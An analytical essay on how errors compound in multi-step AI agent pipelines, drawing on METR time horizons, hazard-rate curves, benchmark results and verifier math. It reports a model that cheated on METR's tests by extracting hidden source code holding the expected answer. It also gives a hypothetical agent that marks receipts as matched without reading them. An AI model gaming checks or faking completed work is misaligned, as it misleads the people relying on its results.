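The success of a chain can depend heavily on one step. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six models on deciding whether to pay an insurance claim and how much to pay. The models got the first decision right on 74% to 80% of claims, but got both the decision and the amount right on only 48% to 73%. Comparing them on the first decision alone would have missed most of the difference between them. The stage with the most errors was also not always the one whose errors were associated with later failures.

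In Barrak's three-model pipelines, most of the failures that later models could not repair began with a flawed plan at the first step. On one set of well-defined programming tasks, GPT-4o introduced an error in 11% of its plans, and Gemini in fewer than 1%. Changing the planner would therefore improve such a pipeline more than spreading the same effort over all three roles.

The loss from uneven steps also depends on which average one holds fixed. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* models a step of difficulty *d* as succeeding with probability *α^d*, where *α* is the AI's quality. Multiplying these probabilities adds the difficulties, so the chain's success depends only on their total. If *α* is 0.95, a chain of twenty steps of difficulty 1 has a 36% chance of success, and so does a chain of ten steps of difficulty 0 and ten of difficulty 2. Uneven steps therefore do no harm when the average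 difficulty is fixed. The apparent loss at a fixed average success rate occurs because an ordinary average gives too little weight to the hardest steps.

### Independent noise in the value of the product

Some work has no threshold between steps. Each step leaves the product with a fraction of its possible value, as in Kremer's model, and the next step carries on with whatever it receives. Let *Qᵢ* be the fraction that remains after step *i*. If the fractions vary independently, the expected value of their product equals the product of their expected values:

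E(*Q₁* × *Q₂* × … × *Qₙ*) = E(*Q₁*) × E(*Q₂*) × … × E(*Qₙ*).

Kremer's uneven worker does perfect work half the time and 90% work the other half. After two such steps, the product is worth 1, 0.9, 0.9 or 0.81, each with a probability of one quarter. The average is 0.9025, or 0.95², the same as for a worker who always does 95% work, so the variation has no effect on expected output.

Variance does affect how far a single result may lie from that average. If every fraction has mean *m* and variance *s*², the variance of the final value after *n* steps is (*m*² + *s*²)*ⁿ* − *m*²*ⁿ*. The table applies this formula to chains in which one of Kremer's three workers does all 20 steps.

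| Worker at every step | Expected final value | Standard deviation | Single results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.358 | 0 | Always 0.358 |
| Uneven | 0.358 | 0.09 | Anywhere from 0.12 to 1, with a median of 0.349 |
| All-or-nothing | 0.358 | 0.48 | Full value 36% of the time, nothing 64% |

Kremer's risk-neutral firm can ignore these differences, but a customer who buys a single product cannot, particularly if a bad result would be costly.

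*Business Arena* (2026) had models run businesses in a simulated marketplace, ten times each, and scored them on final net worth. The choice of model accounted for 64.8% of the variation in scores, and differences between repeated runs of the same model accounted for the other 35.2%. One run is therefore a poor guide to what a model earns on average, though these results don't show that the noise was independent from step to step.

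Noise is harmless to the average only when value counts in proportion at every stage, including the customer's decision. A threshold at the end of the chain is enough to break this condition. If the customer accepts any product worth at least 0.30, the steady worker's products always pass and the uneven worker's pass 75% of the time. Raising the threshold to 0.40 lowers these rates to 0% for the steady worker and 25% for the uneven one.

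### Good runs and bad runs

In many pipelines the steps of one run go well or badly together. A clearly written claim with sharp photographs is easy at every step, and an illegible one is hard at every step. Suppose that half the runs have a per-step success rate of 0.99 and the other half 0.91. The average is still 0.95, but chain success is

½ × 0.99²⁰ + ½ × 0.91²⁰ = 48%,

compared with 36% when every run has a rate of 0.95.

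In a two-step chain, if both steps share a success rate that is equally likely to be *m* + *d* or *m* − *d* on each run, average chain success is the average of (*m* + *d*)² and (*m* − *d*)², which is *m*² + *d*². If one step instead has rate *m* + *d* and the other has rate *m* − *d*, chain success is *m*² − *d*². For longer chains, by Jensen's inequality, the average height of an upward-bending curve at several points is at least its height at the average point. The curve *pⁿ* bends upwards when *n* is two or more, so shared variation raises average chain success.

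If agents attempted every step of 1,000 runs with good input, they would make about 1,000 mistakes whether the runs were all alike or differed. Those mistakes would spoil about 642 runs if the runs were alike, but only about 515 if they differed. This is because more of the mistakes would fall together in the bad runs, and a second mistake does no further harm to a run that has already failed.

For small spreads, sharing the variation across a run multiplies chain success by roughly

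1 + *n*(*n* − 1)*s*²/(2*m*²).

In a chain of *n* steps whose success rates have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, variation between steps lowers chain success by a fraction of about *ns*²/(2*m*²). The same spread raises chain success by about *n* − 1 times as much when all the steps in a run share it, or 19 times as much in a 20-step chain. Compared with a uniform rate of 0.95, an equal split between 0.99 and 0.91 lowers the success of a 20-step chain by about half a percentage point if the rates differ between steps, and raises it by almost 13 points if they differ between runs.

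This is consistent with the general product rule, in which each factor is the success rate among runs that have not yet failed. That rate rises from 95.0% at the first step to 97.7% at the last, even though no agent improves, because 83% of the runs that reach the last step are good ones.

Huseby and Dahl prove a more general version in *STK3405*, a University of Oslo course on reliability. They call the states of a system's components "associated" if any two measures that never fall when a component improves have a covariance of zero or more. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and low together. If components are associated, the expected product of their states is at least the product of their expected states. They prove this by separating one component from the rest, showing that its covariance with the product of the others cannot be negative, and repeating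 the step for the remaining components. An engineer who wrongly assumes that associated components are independent will therefore underestimate the reliability of a series system.

The condition matters because dependence between steps can also lower a chain's success rate. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of two steps that depend on the same coin toss, where one succeeds on heads and the other on tails. Each step has a success rate of 50%, but the chain never succeeds, although multiplying the two rates gives 25%. A fixed time budget could have a similar effect in a real pipeline if an agent that works carefully at the start leaves too little time for the end.

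Most measurements of agents suggest that the segments of a chain tend to succeed or fail together. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested agents on long sequences of dependent calls to other programs. When GPT-5.5 attempted the segments separately, it passed 94.9% of them on average. If failures were independent, that would imply about 35% success over 20 segments, but it completed 72.7% of the full chains. One explanation is that a model that handles the early segments of a session tends to handle the later ones too. Another is that an agent running the full chain did not have to pass every intermediate check again, so the gap overstates the effect of shared variation.

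Failures also clustered in an older coding agent, SWE-agent running on GPT-4. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the agent's code edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain part of that difference, but this hardly matters for chain success, because the steps of a run share the difficulty of their task.

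In a series system with fixed average success rates, an agent that stays confused after an error does no further harm, because the first error has already ruined the run. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues that confused agents do tend to stay confused, and predicts that performance will therefore fall faster with length. Confusion does lower success if it also reduces the average success rate at each step, or if it stops an agent from repairing a mistake it would otherwise have caught.

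### Within-task and between-task variance

To find out whether an agent fails occasionally on all claims or mostly on a few hard ones, an insurer has to run the same claims several times. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, use a standard result, the law of total variance, to separate the two possibilities. If *p* is the agent's success probability on a task and *m* is its average over all tasks, then the variance of a single pass or fail is

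*m*(1 − *m*) = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p*.

The average of *p*(1 − *p*) is the within-task variance, which measures how much outcomes differ when an agent repeats the same task. The variance of *p* is the between-task variance, which measures how much the success probability differs across tasks. Their sum depends only on the average success rate *m*, so when *m* is fixed, lowering one raises the other.

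In the earlier example, one agent has a 70% chance of settling any claim, while the other always settles seven kinds of claim in ten and never settles the rest. Both have a total variance of 0.21, but the first agent's variance is all within tasks and the second's is all between tasks. If a claim has 20 steps and an agent has the same chance of success at each one, the first agent completes fewer than one chain in a thousand and the second completes 70%. The second agent completes more chains because its failures all fall on the same claims, even though both agents have the same average success rate per step.

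Even a small between-task share of the variance can have a large effect on chain success. If the success rate per step is 0.99 for half the claims and 0.91 for the other half, the total variance of one step is 0.0475, of which only 0.0016, or 3.4%, lies between claims. This raises chain success from 36% to 48%. Real differences between kinds of claim can be larger. In *InsClaimBench*, the model Kimi-K2.6 made the right payout decision on 86.8% of car insurance claims and 69.9% of medical ones.

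Variation within a task may also affect a whole run. If an agent starts one attempt with a poor plan and the next with a good one, its success rate changes between runs of the same claim. On a single pass through the chain, this raises average success just as differences between claims do, provided that the average rate at each step stays the same. The distinction matters when a firm retries a claim, because the agent may make a better plan while the claim stays just as hard.

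Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran most agents 64 times on each question and reported the intraclass correlation, which is the between-task share of the total variance. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for reasoning and tools, the correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty level. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which require facts from several documents, GPT-5 with web search was the most accurate agent, at 77.3%, but had the lowest correlation, at 0.50. GPT-4o with web search scored 63.5% and had a correlation of 0.74.

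A low correlation can mean either that an agent is erratic or that the questions are about equally hard for it. The reported figures imply a within-task variance of about 0.09 for GPT-5 and 0.06 for GPT-4o, so GPT-5 did vary more when it repeated a question. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that an accuracy gain in one part of a larger system is trustworthy only if the correlation rises too. That condition is too strict for an agent that does a single independent step, because GPT-5 would pass the step more often despite its lower correlation.

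Their advice is more convincing when one agent does many steps of the same difficulty. Suppose that every step of a chain is as hard as the question it starts from, and that success probabilities across questions follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve often used for probabilities. With the reported accuracies and correlations, both agents would then complete about 42% of 20-step chains, and GPT-4o would do better on longer ones. GPT-5's 14-point lead on single questions would disappear because its failures are less concentrated on particular questions. This result depends heavily on the assumed curve, but it shows how an agent with a lower average success rate can catch up over a long chain.

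### An exact version of the claim

The table gives the effect of each kind of variance in a 20-step chain, together with the average that stays fixed.

| What varies | What stays fixed | Effect | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality around a threshold | Average quality | Lowers chain success, from 97% to 25% when the standard deviation doubles from 0.04 to 0.08 | The average lies above the threshold; below it, the effect reverses |
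| Success rate from step to step | Average success rate over the steps | Lowers chain success slightly, from 35.8% to 35.2% with rates of 0.99 and 0.91 | Large only if some step is very weak |
| Value added or lost at each step, independently | Average value at each step | None on average, but single results become less predictable | No threshold at any step or at the end |
| Success rate from run to run | Average success rate over the runs | Raises chain success, from 36% to 48% with rates of 0.99 and 0.91 | The steps of a run share the same good or bad conditions |

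The claim that high variance lowers a chain's success more than low average skill does is true if "skill" means average quality and each step has an acceptance threshold. Suppose two agents' scores are normally distributed with averages above the threshold, and their steps are independent. The agent with the lower average then completes more chains whenever the distance between its average and the threshold, divided by its standard deviation, is larger than the other agent's.

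If "skill" means the average success rate per step, the claim is generally false. When that average is fixed, moderate differences between steps lower the chain's success rate only slightly, and differences between runs raise it. A lower average reduces the chain's chance of success at every step, and the loss grows with the length of the chain.

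## Whether agents' errors compound in practice

Researchers can test the product rule by comparing an agent's success on short and long jobs. If every stretch of work has the same independent risk of failure, doubling the length of a job squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of its one-hour jobs should complete a quarter of its two-hour jobs and about 6% of its four-hour jobs. In the data on single agents, success falls with length, but more slowly than this. The pattern is less regular between agents, because one agent may repair, pass on or copy another's mistake.

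### Time horizons and a constant hazard rate

Much of the data comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a task by how long a skilled human needs to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a given probability. For example, an agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a skilled human two hours. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and programs score the results.

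Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, tried to explain METR's first results with a single number for each agent. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that this rate stays the same for every minute of human working time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. The agent's 50% horizon, *T*, is then its half-life, and its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

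*S*(*t*) = ½^(*t*/*T*).

This is the product rule applied to minutes instead of steps. An hour of work carries the same risk whether one counts it as a single task or six ten-minute tasks, because the exponents for the six tasks add up to the exponent for the full hour.

The formula also gives the horizon for any other success rate *p* as *T* × ln(1/*p*) ÷ ln 2. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time. From that, Ord's formula gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15. Across all the models, Ord judged by eye that his curve fitted about as well as METR's, which needs two numbers for each agent, and he asked for a formal comparison.

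The human results fitted a constant hazard rate less well. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that the data combined people of different ability, which would slow the decline in success even if each person had a constant hazard rate.

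### A falling hazard rate

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts whose risk of failure changes with age:

*S*(*t*) = ½^((*t*/*T*)^*k*).

The new number, *k*, sets the shape of the curve. When *k* is 1, the formula is the same as Ord's. The hazard rate rises over time when *k* is above 1, as with a machine that wears out, and falls when *k* is below 1, as with a product whose defects show up early. Hamilton found a *k* below 1 for every model, with most near 0.6, and a *k* of about 0.37 for humans.

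In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted this result in February 2026 and gave up the constant hazard rate. He changed his mind because every model departed from a constant rate in the same direction and by a statistically significant amount. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

With *k* at 0.6, the hazard rate falls by 24% each time the length of work already done doubles. The table shows the effect for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

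| | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | Typical model (*k* = 0.6) | Human-like shape (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 90% horizon | 91 minutes | 26 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 3 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 31 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Success on 20-hour tasks | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Success on 40-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 31% |

All three columns describe an agent with the same headline figure, a 50% success rate on tasks that take a human ten hours. A lower *k* makes the agent better at very long tasks and worse at short ones. A chain of 20 independent steps needs a success rate of about 99% per step to succeed 82% of the time. At that rate, the agent could take on steps that each need nine minutes of human work under a constant hazard rate, but only about half a minute with a *k* of 0.6. It may therefore be too unreliable for quite small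 steps in a chain.

Newer models had longer horizons but about the same *k*. Ord was puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. A more human-like *k* would produce that pattern, yet the model's estimated *k* was close to that of the other models. Ord thought noise might explain the mismatch, since there is little data for any single model.

A falling hazard rate also means that the product of success rates on short tasks understates success on a long one. With a 50% horizon of ten hours and a *k* of 0.6, the agent completes 84% of one-hour tasks. Raising 84% to the tenth power gives a predicted success rate of 17.5% on ten-hour tasks, but the agent completes 50% of them. *APIFlow-Bench* found a similar gap between separate segments and full chains.

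### Easy tasks and hard tasks

METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail, so its curves do not show when an agent went wrong. Ord and Hamilton instead inferred the hazard rate by comparing tasks of different lengths. An agent that becomes less likely to fail as it works would produce a falling hazard rate in such data, but so would a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

Suppose an agent starts 500 easy tasks and 500 hard ones, and each hour it fails on 5% of the remaining easy tasks and 50% of the remaining hard ones. In the first hour it fails on 25 easy tasks and 250 hard ones, or 27.5% of the total. The 725 remaining tasks are mostly easy, so in the second hour it fails on only 20.5% of them. In the sixth hour it fails on 6.7% of those still remaining. The hourly failure rate for each kind of task stays constant, and the average falls only because the hard tasks tend to fail earlier. Ord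 had already raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 essay.

METR's data contain a mixture of this kind. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If each task had been a coin toss, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of the tasks, rather than the observed two thirds or so.

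Differences between tasks therefore probably explain much of the falling hazard rate, so a firm should not expect the risk to fall over a long run of similar work. If an insurer's pipeline handles one kind of claim, the hazard rate for that kind may be constant even though the average over all kinds of work falls.

The same distinction determines how to calculate the success rate of a chain of ten one-hour steps. If the difficulty of one step doesn't predict the difficulty of the next, the steps' success rates can simply be multiplied, and the chain succeeds 17.5% of the time. If difficulty varies between jobs but stays the same within each job, the chain succeeds more often, for the same reason that shared variation between good and bad runs helped. METR makes a similar distinction when it defines a task. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand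 times, and reserves "long task" for work such as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

Human working time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, even though a constant hazard rate would give a 30-minute task 15 times the exposure to failure of a 2-minute one. It rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

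Fithian's result is a reason not to split work too finely. If an agent succeeds on 97% of both two-minute and 30-minute tasks, cutting a 30-minute task into fifteen independent two-minute steps would lower its success rate from 97% to 63%. The loss could be smaller, because a two-minute piece of a larger job may be easier than a typical two-minute task. Still, a firm should measure how much more reliable each step becomes before paying for more steps.

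### Horizons at 99%

METR fits its data with a log-logistic curve,

*S*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*T*)^*β*),

where *β* sets how steeply success falls with length. Ord reports that this curve fits METR's data slightly better than the Weibull curve does. In the middle of the range the two give similar answers, but at 99% the Weibull horizon is only a twentieth as long as the log-logistic one. Ord leans slightly towards the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible beforehand, and he calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain".

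METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and such tasks are hard to design and to time with human workers. A few broken tasks could also ruin the estimate, since an agent that fails 1% of the time may fail no more often than the tests themselves.

In a spring 2026 review of its method, METR fitted about a dozen alternative curves. It tested them by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time and predicting the missing results from the rest. The Weibull curve and most versions of the logistic curve did about equally well. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model predicted best, which agrees with Ord's observation that *k* hardly changed as models improved.

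The choice of curve had the largest effect on Claude Opus 4.6, METR's top performer at the time, whose horizon estimates varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. Its horizon was closest to the end of METR's range of tasks, so the data constrained its curve less. Occasional failures on very easy tasks also distort models' curves. METR's standard curve assigns almost no probability to such failures, so a few of them flatten the whole curve. When METR rescored every Opus 4.6 attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had only improved. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

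One of the alternative curves multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so no task has a predicted success rate above 99.5%. METR based this figure loosely on research showing that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts, and did not measure it in agents. If agents do have such a ceiling, a chain of 100 trivial steps succeeds about 61% of the time however short the steps are, and no agent has a 99.9% horizon. In a long pipeline, this baseline failure rate could matter more than the horizon that METR reports.

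### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A time horizon reflects both the ability to work out what to do and the ability to do it correctly many times over. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated the second ability. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and an error in one addition carried over into every later total.

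If accuracy per step stays at *p*, a model has a 50% chance of completing ln 0.5 ÷ ln *p* steps without a mistake, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. The "illusion" in the title is that the 99.9% model seems barely better than the 99% model on a single-step test, although it can complete about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success.

However, accuracy fell as the turns went on, even in models that made almost no mistakes at the start. To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues changed the share of wrong totals in the record of the model's earlier answers and measured accuracy at a later turn. Accuracy fell even when the record had no mistakes, so length alone reduced it. It fell further as the share of mistakes rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models still showed this effect, but models that reasoned in writing before each answer largely avoided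 it.

This experiment is stronger evidence than SWE-agent's lower success rate after failed edits, which may be partly due to harder tasks. Sinha and colleagues kept the task the same and changed only the record, so task difficulty cannot explain their result.

The error rate can rise within one job even though the hazard rate falls in METR's data. METR's curves average over many different tasks, and as runs on the harder tasks fail, the average hazard rate among the remaining runs can fall even if every run gets riskier as it goes on. Sinha and colleagues used one kind of task, which removes most of this effect.

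In a strict series system, length is more harmful than self-conditioning because it makes the first mistake more likely, whereas self-conditioning only adds mistakes to a run that has already failed. Self-conditioning matters in work where an agent could still recover, such as writing software with tests. The models in the experiment date from 2025, and today's leading agents normally reason before they act, so the finding applies most to the small, fast models that firms use for minor steps to save money. A firm can reduce the risk by starting each step with a fresh record that contains only the accepted results, so that the agent does not read its own earlier mistakes.

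### The horizons of late 2026

By May 2026 the best models had become too capable for METR's tasks, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements for METR in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and that GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a working week. The length of task that frontier models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

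If the 50% horizon is a 40-hour week, the 99% horizon is about 35 minutes under a constant hazard rate (*k* = 1) and about two minutes if *k* is 0.6. The 99% horizon must double about six times to reach 40 hours in the first case and about ten times in the second. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months and the shape of the curve doesn't change, models that complete a week's work 99% of the time would arrive in about two years if *k* is 1 and about three years if *k* is 0.6.

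The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times METR relies on in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times are systematically wrong by as much as one person's speed typically differs from another's.

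Cheating also casts doubt on measured horizons. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected such attempts and whether it counted them as failures. An agent that passes a check without doing the work has failed the firm using it, so a horizon that counts cheating as success is too long for planning a pipeline.

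Data on AI companies' own research work give far shorter horizons than METR-style estimates. Naam (2026) compared the two in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, but had to estimate METR horizons for recent models from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. At 80% success, his estimates for the same models were 33 times the horizon of OpenAI's internal work and 41 times that of Google's. His estimate for the best model on 1 September was 26.7 hours, which he gives as 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. The last two ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

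*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Without human help, the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Their success ranged from 79% on monitoring training runs to 25% on complex code for running models.

If both figures refer to human working time, a constant hazard rate with a 12-minute horizon at 80% would imply between 1% and 11% success on tasks of two to four hours, far below the 46% reported. A Weibull curve fits both figures with a *k* between 0.4 and 0.55. The companies' data therefore suggest shorter horizons than METR's, but the decline in success slows with task length about as much as in METR's data, or more. The wide spread between types of task is a likely cause of this slowing.

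Human help also hides some of the compounding. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully in four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Each time a person corrects an agent, the chain in effect restarts from a sound intermediate result, so a success rate that includes such help can't be used to predict how long an agent will work without help before it fails.

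Differences in the tasks and in how long humans take on them could explain the gap between METR's horizons and the companies'. METR's tasks are clearly specified and a program can score them, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and under broader standards of quality. METR's workers also start without background on the task, so they take longer than an employee who already knows the code. The same work therefore counts as a longer task in METR's data than inside a company.

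Naam's post discusses three objections: that the Epoch index may be the wrong basis for the comparison, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies with published data, and that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Even a modest share of impossible tasks could explain a good part of a 33-fold gap. If 15% of the tasks are beyond any agent, perhaps because they need access that the agent lacks, the agent has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. That cuts its 80% horizon by a factor of about four under a constant hazard rate and about nine with a *k* of 0.6.

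It would not make the agents more useful to a firm whose work contains such tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real assignments from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. METR's figures are a reasonable guide for steps with a clear specification and an automatic test. For work that depends on unwritten knowledge or judgement, a firm should plan on horizons closer to those inside the companies.

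### Errors that pass between agents

A chain of several agents is a strict series system only if no agent repairs an earlier mistake. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, 39.3% of the planted errors disappeared later in the chain even without formal checks. If ordinary mistakes disappeared at the same rate, a chain of 20 steps that each fail 5% of the time would succeed 54% of the time instead of 36%. Informal repair therefore slows the compounding but does not stop it.

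The way a team shares its work also affects how errors spread. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, testing 180 combinations of team, model and task. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and every arrangement had the same tools and token budget. In independent teams, several agents worked in parallel without communicating, and the system then combined their answers. In centralised teams, a coordinator divided the work and collected the results. In the other two kinds of team, the agents talked to one another, with or without a coordinator.

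The study's measure of error amplification sets a single agent at 1. Independent teams scored 17.2 and centralised teams 4.4. These scores are more useful for ranking the designs than for predicting the failure rate of a chain. Independent teams cannot have failed 17 times as many tasks as single agents, because the single agents failed far more than about 6% of the time, and 17 times that rate would exceed 100%. The scores suggest that having a coordinator see every result stops many errors from reaching the final answer, though centralised teams still amplified errors more than a single agent did.

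The effect of using a team depended on the type of work. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts, centralised teams did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which every action changes what is possible next, all four kinds of team did 39% to 70% worse. Part of the reason is that the budget was fixed, so the text agents used for messages was no longer available for reasoning. A firm that can pay for more text might lose less. But for a job with closely dependent steps, these results support using one agent throughout, because each handoff can lose information.

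Agents that can see one another's work might also copy a teammate's mistakes or shortcuts. Suppose an insurer's agent marks receipts as matched without reading them. If other agents see the pipeline accept this and do the same, the problem would spread from one claim to many. Shared difficulty only groups a given number of mistakes into fewer runs, but copying would add mistakes and so lower the average success rate.

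How far copying could spread depends on what the agents can see. An agent that receives only a finished result has less to imitate than one that reads its teammates' full record of work. But a narrow handoff also hides the reasons behind a result, and in Barrak's pipelines a structured handoff format removed the large difference between good and bad orderings. A format that passes on facts and sources but leaves out the working history would keep most of the benefit.

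### Delay from the slowest branch

Slow steps can accumulate in the same way as errors. Suppose a job sends 100 calls to a model at once and must wait for all of them, and each call independently has a 1% chance of being slow. The chance that none is slow is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so 63% of jobs are slow. If a normal call takes 10 seconds and a slow one takes two minutes, the average call takes 11 seconds and the average job takes 80. Running the calls one after another would take about 18 minutes, but a single slow call would add only about a tenth to the total. The parallel job is much faster, and its running time depends almost entirely on whether any call is slow. Reducing the share of slow calls from 1% to 0.1% would cut the share of slow jobs from 63% to under 10%, while shortening the average call by only about a second.

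## When checking and repeating work remove errors

The product rule assumes that a bad output always goes on to the next step. A firm can instead check each output and have the agent redo the bad ones, which is the strongest objection to the idea that errors compound. In a 20-step pipeline with a 95% success rate per step, a check that catches nine in ten bad outputs can raise the chain's success rate from 36% to 90%, but only if the agent doesn't repeat its errors on the next attempt.

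### Redoing a step until it passes

A verifier is a test, program, model or person that accepts or rejects a step's output. Suppose an agent does a step well with probability *p*, and the verifier accepts every good output and catches a share *d* of the bad ones. Each attempt can end in three ways:

- The output is good and the verifier accepts it, with probability *p*.
- The output is bad and the verifier misses it, with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).
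- The output is bad and the verifier catches it, with probability (1 − *p*)*d*, and the agent tries again.

A rejected attempt changes nothing except the cost, because the next attempt has the same chances. The step therefore ends well with probability

*S* = *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)).

With *p* at 0.95 and *d* at 0.9, the success rate per step is 0.95 ÷ 0.955, or 99.5%, and 20 such steps all succeed 90% of the time. The agent makes only 1.05 attempts per step on average, so most of the extra work is checking.

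The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of ending well divided by the chance of ending badly. The verifier multiplies the odds by 1/(1 − *d*). Catching 90% of bad outputs improves the odds tenfold, from 19:1 to 190:1. Catching 99% improves them a hundredfold, and the 20-step chain then succeeds 99% of the time.

Real verifiers also reject some good work. If the verifier in the example rejects 10% of good outputs, chain success falls only from 90% to 89%, while the average number of attempts per step rises from 1.05 to 1.16. When attempts are cheap, a firm should prefer a verifier that is too strict to one that is too lenient. The firm also doesn't need many retries, since allowing just one per step gives a chain success of 86%.

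Checking only at the end is less effective than checking every step, and it takes more work. If the same verifier checks only the final result and the firm reruns the whole chain after each rejection, 85% of accepted results are good, but the agents do about 47 steps per result, compared with 21 when every step is checked. The difference in quality is much larger in a 100-step chain, where 6% of accepted results are good with a final check and 59% with a check at every step.

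Some steps can't be redone. In the claims pipeline, an agent can recalculate a payment as often as necessary, but it can't take back a refusal letter that the customer has already read. The firm has to catch errors before steps like these.

### Random and systematic errors

A random error appears on only some attempts at a task, while a systematic error recurs on every attempt. The misread date in the claims example could be either. If the agent reads "03/04" as 4 March because it always assumes the month comes first, it will read the date the same way on every retry.

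Suppose that half of the 5% failure rate at each step is systematic. In 2.5% of cases, the agent then fails however often it tries. In the other 97.5% it fails about 2.6% of the time, and retries with the 90% verifier raise its success rate to 99.7%. Overall, the step ends well 0.975 × 0.997 = 97.2% of the time, and the 20-step chain succeeds 57% of the time instead of 90%. Even a perfect verifier and unlimited retries would give only 0.975²⁰, or 60%. (These figures assume that systematic failures at different steps fall on different claims at random. If they cluster on the same claims, chain success is higher.)

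Unlimited retries can do harm when an error is systematic, because each retry gives the verifier another chance to miss it. If the verifier has a 10% chance of missing each bad output, the chance that it accepts one within ten attempts is 65%. A firm should limit the retries and then hand the step over, for example to a different model or a person.

How soon the firm should hand a step over to a person depends on what people's time costs. Suppose a person always does the step correctly. If the agent gets one retry before the handover, chain success rises from 57% to 86%, and a person has to do a step on about two claims in five. If the firm hands over after the first rejection, chain success is 90%, but people do almost one step per claim.

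Retries also change which kind of variance is better. With a perfect verifier and three attempts at each claim, the earlier agent with a 70% chance of settling any claim settles 97% of them, while the one that always fails on the same three in ten kinds of claim still settles 70%. Within-task variance is useful to a firm that can recognise a good result, because it gives the next attempt a chance to succeed.

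### Majority voting

Without a verifier, a firm can have agents do a step several times and take the most common answer. With three independent attempts, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

If each attempt at a step has a 95% chance of being correct, a majority vote of three independent attempts is correct 99.3% of the time, which gives a 20-step chain an 86% success rate. Five votes per step raise the chain's success rate to 98%.

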